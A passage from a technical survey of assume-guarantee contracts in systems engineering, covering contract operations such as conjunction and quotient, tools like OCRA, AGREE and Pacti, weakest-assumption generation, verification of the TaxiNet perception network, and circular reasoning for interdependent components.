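| Light rain, accurate reading, lead car brakes at 7 m/s², no collision | Active | Active |
| Light rain, reading 3 m off, lead car brakes at 8 m/s², collision | Fails | Idle |
| Light rain, accurate reading, lead car brakes at 8 m/s², collision | Active | Fails |
| Light rain, accurate reading, lead car brakes at 10 m/s², collision | Active | Idle |
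| Heavy rain, reading 3 m off, lead car brakes at 8 m/s², collision | Idle | Idle |

Graebener and colleagues use the composed contract to trace a system-level failure back to the few conditions that could have caused it, so that engineers don't have to check every line of a log. Their method can't detect a fault that has not yet caused such a failure. In the last two rows, the cars collide although both suppliers have kept their contracts, so the method has no component to identify as the cause.

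### Conjunction and quotient

Conjunction combines two contracts for the same component. For saturated contracts it is (A₁ ∪ A₂, G₁ ∩ G₂), so the environment only has to satisfy one of the two assumptions, and each guarantee applies when its own assumption is true. The follower that keeps 56.5 m could have a second contract that guarantees any impact is slower than 7 m/s if the lead car brakes at no more than 10 m/s². The conjunction guarantees no collision when the lead car brakes at up to 8 m/s², and no impact at 7 m/s or faster when it brakes at between 8 and 10 m/s². This is more useful than the first contract alone, which allows the follower to do anything once the lead car brakes harder than 8 m/s². A related operation, merging, requires both assumptions to hold.

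The quotient answers a purchasing question: given a contract for the whole system and one for the part that already exists, what must the missing part do? For a system contract (A₁, G₁) and an existing part (A₂, G₂), it is:

(A₁ ∩ G₂, (G₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(A₁ ∩ G₂))

The missing part may rely on the system's assumption and on the existing part's guarantee. It must provide the system's guarantee and whatever the existing part assumes. If the carmaker starts with the system contract (L ∩ R, N) and the follower, the quotient requires a sensor accurate to 1 m whenever the rain is light and the lead car and road behave as assumed. The sensor above does slightly more, since its accuracy depends only on the rain.

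The quotient is the least demanding contract that lets the whole system meet its requirement, so a component completes the system exactly when its contract refines the quotient. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) uses this property to describe delegation, treating the task handed to an agent as the quotient of the system's requirement by what the rest of the system already guarantees.

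Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Pacti*, used a quotient to calculate how good a self-driving car's object detector must be. The car must stop at a crosswalk for a pedestrian but not for other objects. They took a contract for the controller and the required probability of safe behaviour, which was higher at short distances, and calculated that the detector must recognise a pedestrian with a probability of at least 1.02 − 0.063d, where d is the distance to the crosswalk, between 1 and 10 units. The required rate is about 96% at a distance of 1 and falls with distance to a minimum of 60%. Li and colleagues had found that few published proofs state such conditions on perception. Here the calculation produces the condition, and an engineer can compare it with the detector's results on a test set. The numbers are valid only for this controller and for detection rates in the range that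 the team sampled.

### Whether a contract binds the environment

Suppose two suppliers describe the same follower. One assumes that the lead car never brakes harder than 8 m/s² and guarantees no collision. The other assumes nothing about the lead car and guarantees no collision unless the lead car brakes harder than 8 m/s². Exactly the same cars satisfy both descriptions, so the two contracts are equivalent if a contract only means "if A, then G".

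Cimatti and Tonetta (2014), in *Contracts-refinement proof system for component-based embedded systems*, reject this reading. Like Meyer with his courier firm, they say a contract states two separate duties, one for the component and one for its environment. The first supplier's contract then forbids using the follower behind a car that can brake at 10 m/s², while the second supplier's contract allows it. If an environment violates the assumption, they hold that "the architecture is not correct", even if every component fulfils its contract. The refinement rule above fits their view because it compares assumptions as well as guarantees. Under that rule, the second supplier's contract refines the first one's, but the first does not refine the second.

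Under Cimatti and Tonetta's reading, an engineer who divides a system into components has to prove two kinds of statement. The components' contracts must together imply the contract of the system. In addition, each component's assumption must follow from the system's assumption and the contracts of the other components. In the car example, the second requirement produces one statement for the follower and one for the sensor:

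- Light rain, a lead car and road that behave as assumed, and a sensor that fulfils its contract together imply everything the follower assumes.
- The system's assumption implies that the rain is light, which is all the sensor assumes.

If the carmaker forgot to mention rain in the system's contract, the second statement would be false, and the carmaker could trace the failed proof directly to the sensor's rain limit.

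The stricter interpretation can reject a safe design. If the car has a second sensor that works in any weather, and the follower uses the shorter of the two distance readings, the car is safe in heavy rain. The proof still fails, because the first sensor is operating outside its assumption. That sensor's supplier can fix this by rewriting its contract in the second style, assuming nothing about rain and guaranteeing accuracy only when the rain is light.

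That seems a small drawback if it reveals a false assumption before anyone drives the car. A contract can't bind the rain, so the duty falls on the people who decide where and when the car may drive. Under the bare implication, everyone kept their contract in the collisions in the last two rows of the table, but under the stricter reading, someone broke theirs by putting the car on a road where its assumptions did not hold.

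### What the tools compute

Most contract tools check contracts that a designer has already written. OCRA, which Cimatti, Dorigatti and Tonetta present in *OCRA* (2013), takes a system with its components and contracts, generates the two kinds of statement described above and tries to prove them. If a statement is false, OCRA can return a counterexample, a trace on which the component contracts hold but the required statement does not. For contracts over discrete steps with yes-or-no variables, OCRA can in principle always decide whether the statements are true. No algorithm can do this for every contract that includes continuous quantities such as speed, so for these OCRA searches for counterexamples and may not reach an answer.

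Cimatti and Tonetta used OCRA on a wheel-braking system for aircraft. The system must apply the brakes within ten time units of a pedal signal, as long as its two pedal signals always agree and no more than one fault occurs. Another team had already published contracts for this system, and Cimatti and Tonetta found with OCRA that some details of the refinement were missing.

AGREE, from Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota, checks contracts attached to a model of a system's architecture. *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (2015) describes how AGREE translates the contracts into a model checker's input language, then tries to prove each component's contract from those of its subcomponents. A guarantee has to be true at a given moment only if the assumption has been true at every moment until then. Cimatti and colleagues classify AGREE among the tools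 that treat a contract as an implication.

AGREE takes the contracts of the lowest-level components as true because those components have no subcomponents. *From Design Contracts to Component Requirements Verification* (2016) warns that engineers have to verify these contracts outside the tool, and that an error in a test or code review can make the whole result wrong. It proposes automatically translating the contracts into the language of the component's software so that another verification tool can check them.

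A contract that no component could implement causes similar problems. According to *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (2015), such contracts led to incorrect "proofs" in companies and classrooms, and engineers who want to complete a proof can end up changing a requirement until nothing can meet it. In the car example, the system's proof would be easier if the sensor contract promised exact readings in all weather, but nobody could build such a sensor.

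The theory is less useful for components that engineers can only test. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) leaves open whether methods for testing a single property can be soundly extended to contracts.

Pacti calculates new contracts instead of checking existing ones. As *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024) explains, the user lists a component's inputs and outputs and writes its assumptions and guarantees as linear inequalities. Pacti can then return the contract of the combined system or of a missing part.

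The set formulas alone give a result that is hard to read because it still contains variables internal to the system. Incer and colleagues show how Pacti removes these variables, using an example of two components connected in series. The first takes input i and produces output o. It assumes i ≤ 2 and guarantees o ≤ i. The second takes o as input and produces o′. It assumes o ≤ 1 and guarantees o′ ≤ o. Pacti returns a contract for the whole system that assumes i ≤ 1 and guarantees o′ ≤ i. Pacti has replaced the assumption about o with a stricter assumption about i, which the user of the system can observe.

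The same would happen in the car example if the sensor's maker published an error bound that grows linearly with rainfall instead of a single limit. Suppose the error is at most 0.1 m for each mm/h of rain, in rain of up to 20 mm/h. The follower tolerates an error of 1 m, so the combined system assumes that rain stays at or below 10 mm/h. The sensor's maker no longer has to guess what accuracy the carmaker needs.

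To get such short answers, Pacti may return a contract that assumes slightly more and guarantees slightly less than the exact composition. This is safe, because any system that satisfies the exact contract also satisfies the looser one. Pacti will not compose two components that feed each other if both make assumptions about what they receive, a circular case that needs special proof rules. The restriction to linear inequalities is also a limitation, because the safe-distance formula squares the speeds. An engineer would have to fix the speeds, as in the example, or approximate the curve with straight lines.

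### Contracts that involve time

A rule such as "whenever the gap is unsafe, the follower brakes within a second" relates different moments on a trace. OCRA and AGREE can check contracts with such rules, but until recently no tool could compute their composition or quotient and express the result in terms of the interface alone. Narter, Zhao and Incer added this ability to Pacti in October 2026 (*Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, 2026).

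Their method works for GR(1), a restricted form of temporal logic whose conditions must hold at the start of a trace, at every step, or infinitely often. An emergency-braking system might assume that the nearest obstacle is at least 20 m away at the start, that the distance never exceeds 30 m, and that the road becomes clear infinitely often.

The hard part is to remove the internal variables. For an assumption φ that mentions an internal variable y, the exact solution is:

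∀y (Γ ⇒ φ)

Γ stands for the constraints the contracts already place on y, including the other component's guarantee. The formula describes the situations in which φ is true for every value of y that Γ permits. With temporal conditions, the exact solution may not be expressible in GR(1). Narter and colleagues therefore treat each condition separately over a limited number of time steps, where an automated solver can eliminate y. The resulting assumption is always sufficient, but it may be stronger than necessary.

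One example is an emergency-braking system with a supervisor, which issues speed commands, and a vehicle, which carries them out. The supervisor treats the road as clear when the nearest obstacle is more than 15 m away. When the obstacle is 16 m away, the supervisor may command a speed as low as 1.6 m/s, but the vehicle's contract assumes that any command to keep moving is for at least 2 m/s. This conflict isn't stated in either contract. When Pacti composed the two contracts, it added the assumption that the obstacle is at least 20 m away whenever the road counts as clear.

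Together with the supervisor's own rules, the new assumption excludes every distance between 15 and 20 m, which a car approaching an obstacle has to pass through. The model advances in one-second steps, so a trace could skip those distances, but nothing ensures that it will. Most of the numbers in the example are illustrative, so the result isn't evidence against a real braking system. But an engineer who got this result would do better to change the supervisor or the vehicle than to accept the assumption as a condition on traffic. A tool can make two components formally compatible by assuming that the environment never produces the cases where they conflict, and someone has to read the computed assumption to notice.

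The calculation takes about a second for this system, which has five internal variables. In some cases, the running time increases steeply with the number of variables. In one set of tests with yes-or-no variables, removing six took 27 seconds and removing eight took more than ten minutes. An exact method based on automata was faster when there were many variables to remove, but slower when there were many conditions requiring something to happen again and again. It took 62 seconds with five such conditions and more than 300 with six, while the new method took less than half a second with eight.

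Narter and colleagues also compared their results with exact answers on thousands of small random problems and found no unsound result. But the method found the exact assumption in only about 35% of the nontrivial problems. In the others, the computed assumption was stronger than necessary, so an engineer who relied on it could reject an environment in which the system would have been safe.

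## Computing the weakest assumption a component needs

Engineers often start with a guess about what a component needs. In the car example, someone without the formula for the safe gap might guess that a follower keeping a 56.5 m gap at 72 km/h is safe as long as the lead car never brakes harder than 6 m/s². That is true, but the assumption is too strong because it excludes lead cars that brake at 7 or 8 m/s², which the follower can also handle. A guess of 10 m/s² is too weak, since a lead car can stay within that limit and still cause a collision. The least restrictive limit that keeps the follower safe is 8 m/s².

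Software with many interacting threads has no such formula. Developers used to check a component in an environment that could do anything, and often got a counterexample that could never occur in the real system. They then added an assumption to exclude it and tried again. *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification* (Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer, 2002) replaced this trial and error with an algorithm that computes the weakest assumption, the least restrictive condition on the environment that still makes the component safe.

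### What "weakest" means

The algorithm works on labelled transition systems. A model of this kind consists of states and the transitions between them, and each transition is labelled with an event such as "acquire lock". The assumption may mention only events from a chosen set, its alphabet Σ. For a component M and a safety property P, the weakest assumption A_w is the one that makes this statement true for every environment N:

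N satisfies A_w if and only if M ‖ N satisfies P

The symbol ‖ means that the two systems run side by side and perform their shared events together. The component never violates P in an environment that satisfies A_w, but it can violate P in any other environment. Requiring A_w therefore excludes every unsafe environment and no safe ones.

According to *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013), every finite-state component has a weakest assumption, and an algorithm can construct it. An ordinary model checker reports whether a property is true. The algorithm of Giannakopoulou and colleagues has three possible results: the component is safe in every environment, in none, or in exactly those that satisfy the assumption the algorithm returns.

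### The algorithm step by step

Giannakopoulou and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a program, the writer, that updates a shared variable. The writer acquires a lock, enters the section of code that changes the variable, leaves the section and releases the lock. Another program has its own section of code that accesses the variable, and it can use the same lock. The two programs must never be in their sections at the same time. The component consists of the writer and the lock, and the other program is the environment.

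1. Compose the component with the complement of the property, an automaton that moves to an error state as soon as something violates the property. If the combined model can't reach the error state, the component is safe in every environment and the algorithm stops.
2. Hide the internal events, in this case everything the writer does. These events can still happen, but the environment can't observe or prevent them.
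3. Propagate the error backwards. If hidden events alone can lead from a state to the error, that state becomes an error too. For example, nothing has gone wrong yet when the other program enters its section without the lock, but the writer could now take the lock and enter its own section at any moment. If the initial state becomes an error, no environment can keep the component safe.
4. Determinise the model. Once events are hidden, one sequence of visible events may lead to several different states. The algorithm merges them into a single state, which counts as an error if any of them does, because the environment has no control over which one occurs.
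5. Complete the model. Some events can't happen in some states, such as releasing a lock that the program does not hold. The algorithm sends each missing event to an extra state in which everything is allowed, since there is no reason to restrict what never occurs.
6. Remove the error state and all transitions into it. The remaining model is the weakest assumption.

For the writer, the result has three ordinary states and the extra state from step 5:

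| State of the other program | Allowed next | Forbidden next | Unrestricted, because the lock prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside its section, without the lock | Acquire | Enter, leave | Release |
| Outside its section, with the lock | Enter, release | Leave | Acquire |
| Inside its section, with the lock | Leave | Enter, release | Acquire |

The other program must therefore acquire the lock before it enters its section and leave the section before it releases the lock. The algorithm derived this rule, which a programmer would expect, from the component and the property.

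Giannakopoulou and colleagues also tried the algorithm on part of the software for K9, an experimental Mars rover at NASA's Ames Research Center. This part monitors conditions and shares a variable with the main program. Its model, including the locks and the property, had 426 states, and the assumption had 12. To their surprise, the assumption was weaker than the rule that the main program must hold the lock whenever it uses the variable. While the main program holds the lock, only that program can change the variable, so it can never read a value that it did not write. The assumption therefore allowed the main program to do anything after such a read. This is correct but makes the assumption harder to read than the rule a programmer would have written.

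A second check was more useful to the developers. One of them suspected that the code violated a rule about the order in which the two parts read and cleared a variable, but could not find an execution that violated it. The algorithm returned a seven-state assumption requiring the main program to acquire a lock before reading the variable and to hold the lock until it has cleared the variable. The design satisfied this assumption.

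Determinisation can take a lot of time and memory because a model with n states has up to 2ⁿ sets of states that the algorithm might have to merge. In the rover study, it caused little trouble because backward propagation had already removed most of the ambiguity. The algorithm handles only safety properties, so it can't compute what a component needs from its environment to eventually finish a task. It can also return an assumption that is correct but useless, such as that the environment holds a lock forever, so the component never does anything. Giannakopoulou and colleagues take such a result as a sign that the component itself is faulty.

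### Learning an assumption from queries

If the computer runs out of memory before this algorithm finishes, it produces no result. *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification* (Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu, 2003) describes a method that builds the assumption gradually instead. It uses L*, Dana Angluin's algorithm for learning an unknown set of event sequences by sending queries to a "teacher". Here the teacher is a model checker, and the set contains the sequences that the weakest assumption allows.

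L* first submits individual sequences to the teacher, which simulates each one on the component and reports whether it could lead to a violation. L* builds a candidate assumption from the answers, and the teacher checks whether the component can violate the property under that assumption. If it can, the assumption is too weak, and the teacher returns a sequence that the next candidate must exclude. If it can't, the teacher checks whether the rest of the system satisfies the assumption. If it does, the proof is complete. Otherwise, some sequence violates the assumption, and the teacher runs that sequence on the component. If the sequence leads to a violation of the property, the system has a real fault. If it is harmless, the candidate was too strong, and the next one must allow the sequence.

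Cobleigh and colleagues illustrate this with a communication channel. An input component accepts an item and sends it to an output component, which delivers the item and then acknowledges it. The property is that inputs and outputs alternate, starting with an input. The first candidate lets the output component acknowledge an item without delivering it, after which a second input could arrive too early. The second candidate requires delivery before acknowledgement. The output component satisfies it, so the process stops. This candidate is stronger than necessary because it forbids some sequences with two sends in a row, which are harmless since the input component never sends twice without an acknowledgement. With an output component that could accept several sends in a row, L* took two more candidates to reach the weakest assumption.

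Stopping early is an advantage when verifying one particular system. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) notes that the learned assumption is often much smaller than the weakest one. Stopping early is less useful to an engineer who wants to know every environment in which a component is safe. For that purpose, Cobleigh and colleagues suggest replacing the check against the rest of the system with a set of test sequences that would expose any error in the candidate assumption.

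On the K9 software, L* produced candidate assumptions with one, two, three and five states before the process found that the system violated the property. The largest model searched had 464 states, compared with 3,630 for a direct check of the whole system, but the process took 8.6 seconds instead of 0.5. The property, which concerns reading and clearing a variable, appears to be the same one the design had passed a year earlier. The 2003 article does not explain the different verdict, which may come from a change in the model.

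### Mining an assumption from data

Many components, such as an engine controller with continuous signals, have no convenient finite-state model. Engineers can run simulations, record which inputs lead to acceptable outputs, and look for a formula that separates those inputs from the rest. *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models* (2020) describes a method that learns such formulas with decision trees. The formulas are in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "the speed stays below 20 m/s for the first ten seconds", and the method learns both the form of the statement and its numbers. It then looks for counterexamples to refine the formula. *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (2021) pairs an evolutionary search for formulas with a model checker.

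A formula that fits the recorded runs may be too weak, because an input that nobody simulated could satisfy it and still cause a failure. It could also be too strong if the simulations covered only some of the inputs the component can handle. So checking the formula after mining it matters more than how well it fits the data.

More recent tools also accept assumptions that are not the weakest. *AutoSOUP* (2026) describes a tool that checks software components for memory errors. The tool first assumes that the environment can pass in almost anything, which produces false alarms, such as a reported crash on a null pointer when the actual caller always supplies a valid array. It then infers a precondition that would prevent the crash and checks whether the callers satisfy it. If they do, the precondition becomes an explicit assumption in the proof. Otherwise the tool treats the crash as a possible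 real error. Finding the weakest preconditions often takes too much computation, so the tool doesn't require them, but a reviewer can still read the list of preconditions it infers.

Narter and colleagues describe an extension of the contract checker OCRA that searches for weaker assumptions by adjusting the parameters of a contract a designer has already written. Their method, which handles temporal contracts, also produces assumptions that are sufficient but not necessarily the weakest.

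### An aircraft steered by a neural network

Neural networks are a good test for this approach because it is hard to prove much about them directly. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) is an early demonstration on an experimental system that keeps aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. The system's 24-layer network, TaxiNet, estimates from a camera picture how far the aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle it is pointing. A controller uses these estimates to steer.

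Nobody has a mathematical description of every picture the camera might take, so the researchers left the camera and the network out and modelled only the controller and the moving aircraft. The industrial partner supplied two safety limits: the aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centre line and must never point more than 35 degrees away from it. The researchers first checked that the system respects both limits when every estimate is correct. They then let the estimates be arbitrarily wrong and computed the weakest assumption about them that keeps the aircraft within both limits.

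They changed one step of the 2002 algorithm so that errors propagate backwards through changes of position as well as through hidden events. An assumption about the network may restrict the estimates but not the aircraft's true position, because the network has no control over what the camera sees.

The simplest model divides the distance into three ranges (left of the centre, within 2.7 m of it, and right of it) and the heading into three (left, roughly straight, and right). The controller can go straight, turn left or turn right. This model has 99 states, and the assumption about the sequence of estimates has 7. With 101 distance ranges, the model has 92,709 states and the assumption has 301. The computation for the larger model took 82 seconds on a laptop.

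The researchers also computed an assumption that mentions the true position as well as the estimate, and extracted from it requirements that apply to single pictures. One of them concerns an aircraft that is between 2.7 and 8 m to the right of the centre line and pointing at least 11.66 degrees further to the right. The network must then return one of three estimates:

- the correct one
- the correct distance range with a roughly straight heading
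- the correct heading range with a position near the centre line

All three make the controller turn the aircraft left. The other six possible estimates would make the aircraft go straight and leave the taxiway, or turn right and exceed the 35-degree limit. So the requirement allows errors that don't affect safety, and engineers can test it on any picture for which they know the aircraft's true position. The industrial partner used such requirements to help decide what to demand of the network.

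The published model includes error rates measured on 11,108 images. If errors in distance and heading are independent, as that model assumes, these rates imply that the network meets this requirement only about 74% of the time. It fails so often because it frequently reports that an aircraft off to one side is near the centre line, or that one pointing right is heading straight. An overall accuracy figure wouldn't reveal this, because it counts dangerous errors the same as any others.

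### Permissive or observable

The assumption about true and estimated positions is hard to check while the aircraft is moving, because checking it requires the true position, which the system uses the network to estimate. Sometimes another sensor can supply the true position. Otherwise, the assumption has to be about estimates alone, so that a monitor can check it from the network's output.

An assumption is weakest only for a given alphabet of events. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that removing events from the alphabet can only make the weakest assumption more restrictive. For example, if an estimate is safe in some positions and dangerous in others, an assumption that mentions the position can forbid the estimate only where it is dangerous. An assumption that can't distinguish these positions has to forbid the estimate everywhere.

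In the worst case, the assumption is empty, meaning that no behaviour of the environment is acceptable. This would happen in the car example if the follower's assumption could mention only rainfall. No limit on the rain would be enough, because the lead car can brake at 10 m/s² on a dry day. An engineer who gets an empty assumption has to add something to the interface or change the component.

The same problem arises in monitoring more generally. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) deals with monitors that receive only images, although the safety conditions concern distances and speeds. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) notes that a safety condition on a system's state generally can't be restated as a condition on observations without losing precision.

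TaxiNet's seven-state assumption isn't empty, but only because the model is so simple. The aircraft always starts on the centre line, and there is no wind or tyre slip. The estimates determine the commands, which determine exactly where the aircraft goes. The seven states are the combinations of position and heading that it can safely reach. A monitor based on this assumption in effect tracks the aircraft's position and heading by dead reckoning.

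As a result, a network that ignored the camera and always reported "on the centre line, pointing straight" would never violate the assumption. This is safe in the model, because an aircraft that starts straight and never turns stays on the line, but on a real taxiway the aircraft would slowly drift off.

The monitor can also raise an alarm when all the network's estimates are correct. Suppose a gust pushes the aircraft to the right and turns it to the right. The network estimates the new position and heading correctly, and the controller turns left, which straightens the aircraft. The network then correctly estimates that the aircraft is still too far right, and the controller turns left again. But the model contains no gust, so in the model the first turn took the aircraft to the left of the centre line and the second will take it past the 35-degree limit. The monitor therefore raises an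 alarm.

So the safety guarantee covers any network and any lighting, but only for an aircraft that moves exactly as the model describes. Adding wind to the model would make the guarantee more realistic, but it would also make the estimates-only assumption stricter, and possibly empty, because the estimates would no longer determine where the aircraft is.

### Violations over long runs

Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated how often the network would violate the monitored assumption, by combining the measured error rates with the model of the aircraft. They did this for two versions of the network with different accuracy. The calculation confirmed that the monitored system never crosses either safety limit. For both versions, the probability that the network violates the assumption at some point tends to 1 as the run gets longer, but it rises much more slowly for the more accurate one.

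Any error rate that does not fall over time has this effect. If the chance of a violation were 1% at each step, for example, the chance of at least one violation would be 63% over 100 steps and more than 99% over 500. In the model, the monitor responds to a violation by aborting the run before the aircraft can leave the taxiway. But an aircraft that often stops on a taxiway is of little use, so the designers still need an accurate network or a good way to continue after an alarm.

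### Extensions since 2025

A contract like TaxiNet's doesn't show how safe the system is when the network fails to meet it. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), Watson, Alur and colleagues therefore take the network's error rates as given and calculate the probability of an accident. They divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark and found that the network estimated the heading correctly for 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones.

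The calculation assumes that the aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight, with a probability of at least 90%. Over two stretches of 20 steps each, the worst-case probability of straying too far from the centre line is 3% in bright light and 55% in the dark. Mixing all the images gives 31%, which is far too high for bright light and too low for the dark.

Watson and colleagues also compute a weakest assumption, but about where the aircraft starts. Let b list the probability of an accident from each starting state, and let x list the probability of starting in each state. The total probability of an accident is then x · b, and the weakest condition that keeps it at or below a chosen limit ε is:

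x · b ≤ ε

This condition is easy to compute and to explain to an operator. It is valid only if the images represent the operating conditions on the day, and somebody has to decide in advance which operating conditions to distinguish.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) addresses the hidden position more directly. Its system tracks how likely each possible true position is, given all the estimates and actions so far. It learns the network's error rates from a limited number of labelled images, so it uses a range for each rate, which produces a set of possible probabilities for the positions. It permits an action only if the action is safe with at least a chosen probability under every member of this set. If the model of the aircraft's movement allows for gusts, a correct report of a gust would then shift the probabilities and need not cause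 an alarm.

In exchange, the guarantee becomes probabilistic and covers a limited number of steps. It also depends on the true error rates staying within the ranges the system learned. Fog or a dirty lens could push them outside those ranges. In tests on TaxiNet and three other systems, the method was safer than existing ones. But the version with the guarantee was too slow for the largest models, and the faster, sampling-based version has no guarantee.

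Other researchers work with continuous positions and speeds, and ask how large an estimation error the controller can tolerate. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) checks whether a controller stays safe under the worst possible sequence of perception errors and disturbances. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) points out that the estimation error keeps changing as new measurements arrive, so a fixed safety margin added to each estimate may be large enough now but too small a few seconds later.

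A perception contract is a bound on the estimation error that is sufficient to prove the whole system safe. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) warns that a new environment can violate such a bound, and proposes measuring how valid the assumptions are there. This measurement seems necessary for TaxiNet too, because its accuracy depends so much on the light.

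*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) replaces the camera and network with a learned model of what they produce, and verifies the controller together with that model. The engineer no longer has to find a condition that the network must satisfy, but has to assume that the model behaves like the real camera and network. This assumption may be harder to test than TaxiNet's requirements on single pictures, because it concerns everything the perception system might do and not only the errors that endanger the aircraft.

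## Discharging assumptions on the other components

TaxiNet's developers could only test whether their network met the controller's assumption. If an assumption concerns a component that engineers can model mathematically, they can try to prove it instead. The basic rule combines two proofs:

⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩ together give ⟨true⟩ M₁ ‖ M₂ ⟨P⟩

⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ means that component M has property P in every environment that satisfies A. If ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩ both hold, where "true" means that M₂ needs no assumption, then M₁ and M₂ guarantee P when they run side by side. In the communication channel from Cobleigh and colleagues' learning example, M₁ is the input component, M₂ is the output component, and A is the condition that each item is delivered before it is acknowledged. A doesn't have to be the weakest assumption under which M₁ guarantees P, as long as M₂ can guarantee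 it.

### Components that rely on each other

The basic rule needs one component with an unconditional guarantee. In the car example, suppose hard braking tips the distance sensor towards the road, so its maker guarantees accurate readings only while the follower brakes at no more than 7 m/s². The follower's designers guarantee that it never brakes harder than that, but only while the readings are accurate, because a false reading could trigger an emergency stop. Each contract now assumes what the other guarantees, so neither can be proved first. The composition formula for contracts doesn't help, because it leaves the assumption that the sensor and the follower never both go wrong on the same trace, and nothing outside the car can ensure that. This is the circular case that Pacti does not compose.

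When two guarantees each follow from the other, concluding that both hold is circular and only sometimes valid. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) uses two one-line programs to show when it is valid. One program repeatedly copies the variable d into c, and the other repeatedly copies c into d. Both variables start at 0. The first program guarantees that c is always 0 if d is always 0, and the second guarantees that d is always 0 if c is always 0. The circular argument concludes that both variables are always 0, which is true because the programs only ever copy zeros.

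The circular argument fails when "eventually 1" replaces "always 0" in the contracts. The same two programs satisfy the new contracts, because if either variable becomes 1, the other program will copy it. The argument would then imply that both variables eventually become 1, but they stay at 0 because neither program changes its variable until the other does.

The difference is that "always 0" can only become false at a particular moment. If a variable ever changed, there would be a first moment when this happened. Until then the other variable would have been 0, so the program that made the change would have broken its guarantee while its assumption still held, which its contract rules out. Neither program can be the first to break its guarantee, so neither ever does. This argument doesn't work for "eventually 1". Failures of that guarantee, which Abadi and Lamport call "sins of omission",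 have no first moment, because a variable that has been 0 for any length of time could still become 1 later.

A *safety property* is one that can become false only through a violation at some moment. A *liveness property* requires something to happen eventually. The two guarantees in the car are safety properties, so the circular argument can work for them.

### When the circular argument is sound

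The argument also depends on how the contracts treat time. "If d is always 0, then c is always 0" does not mention the order of events. If c and d both jump to 5 at the same moment, both assumptions are false, so both implications are true and neither program has broken its contract. The implication even allows c to change first, as long as d changes later. Abadi and Lamport therefore require a guarantee to remain true at least one step longer than its assumption. For the program that writes c, this means that for every step n:

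if d = 0 at all steps before n, then c = 0 at all steps up to and including n

At step 0 there are no earlier steps, so c must start at 0 whatever d does. The contract for d is the same with the variables swapped. If both variables are 0 at all steps before n, the two contracts make both 0 at step n. By induction, they are always 0.

For the car, each reading must be accurate if the follower has kept to its braking limit up to that moment, and each braking command must stay within the limit if all earlier readings were accurate. Both guarantees then hold for the whole drive, provided the first reading is accurate and the first command is within the limit.

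Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy introduced the one-step delay in 1981, for processes that send each other messages. In *Layering Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Hierarchical System Design* (2018), Filippidis and Murray explain that the delay lets engineers assemble interdependent components without circular reasoning, because the guarantee for the next step depends only on what the environment has already done.

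Abadi and Lamport (1993), in *Composing Specifications*, gave a more general result, the Composition Principle. It requires each component to satisfy its contract, and it requires the two conditions that OCRA checks: the components' guarantees must imply the system's, and each component's assumption must follow from those guarantees and the system's assumption. They showed that the principle is valid when all the assumptions are safety properties. Their contracts in that paper were plain implications, but they also took into account that a component can't control its environment. A component that breaks its guarantee can't rely on the environment to break the assumption afterwards, so no real component can satisfy the implication that way.

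The guarantees may include liveness properties, which is useful because a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. For example, an engineer can require a component to eventually answer each request. Under this theorem, however, no other component may assume that the answer will eventually arrive.

Some proofs do need liveness assumptions, and Tsay and others have developed rules that allow them. The usual remedy is to avoid circular dependencies. Filippidis and Murray describe a building where a security controller operates the doors and people need to go in and out repeatedly. The controller guarantees that a door will eventually open after someone swipes a card there and stands in front of the camera. People can do both before the door opens, so the controller and the people never wait for each other. Filippidis and Murray's algorithm turns a specification for a whole system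 into component specifications whose liveness requirements are never circular.

### Programs that share memory

Programs that share memory can interfere with each other between any two steps. In the 1970s, Susan Owicki and David Gries developed a method for proving such programs correct. An engineer proves each program correct separately, then checks that no statement in one program can falsify any claim in the other's proof. This check requires the full text of both programs, and a change to either one means more checks.

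Cliff Jones's method, now called rely-guarantee reasoning, uses two conditions in place of the other program's text. A program's rely condition describes the changes other programs may make to the shared memory, and its guarantee condition limits the changes the program itself makes. Two programs can run together if each one's guarantee condition implies the other's rely condition.

Abadi and Lamport's 1995 article contains an example that fits this method. Two programs together compute the greatest common divisor of a and b. One subtracts b from a whenever a is larger, and the other subtracts a from b whenever b is larger. If a starts at 12 and b at 18, b becomes 6 and then a becomes 6, which is the greatest common divisor.

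In a more realistic version, the program that changes a first copies b into its own memory and then subtracts the copy. This is correct only if b stays the same in between. If a were 12 and something changed b from 10 to 4 after the program had copied it, a would become 2 instead of 8. With a′ and b′ for the values after a step by the other program, the conditions are:

- The program that changes a relies on a′ = a, and on b′ = b whenever a > b.
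- The program that changes b guarantees a′ = a, and b′ = b unless b > a.

The guarantee implies the rely condition, because a and b can't each be larger than the other. Swapping a and b gives the conditions for the opposite direction. The two programs depend on each other, but each condition concerns a single step, so the circular argument is sound for the same reason as in the copying example. The engineer must also check that every claim in a program's proof remains true after any step that the rely condition allows. For example, the claim that the copy of b is up to date when a is larger remains true because the other program can't change b then.

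### Finding proofs component by component

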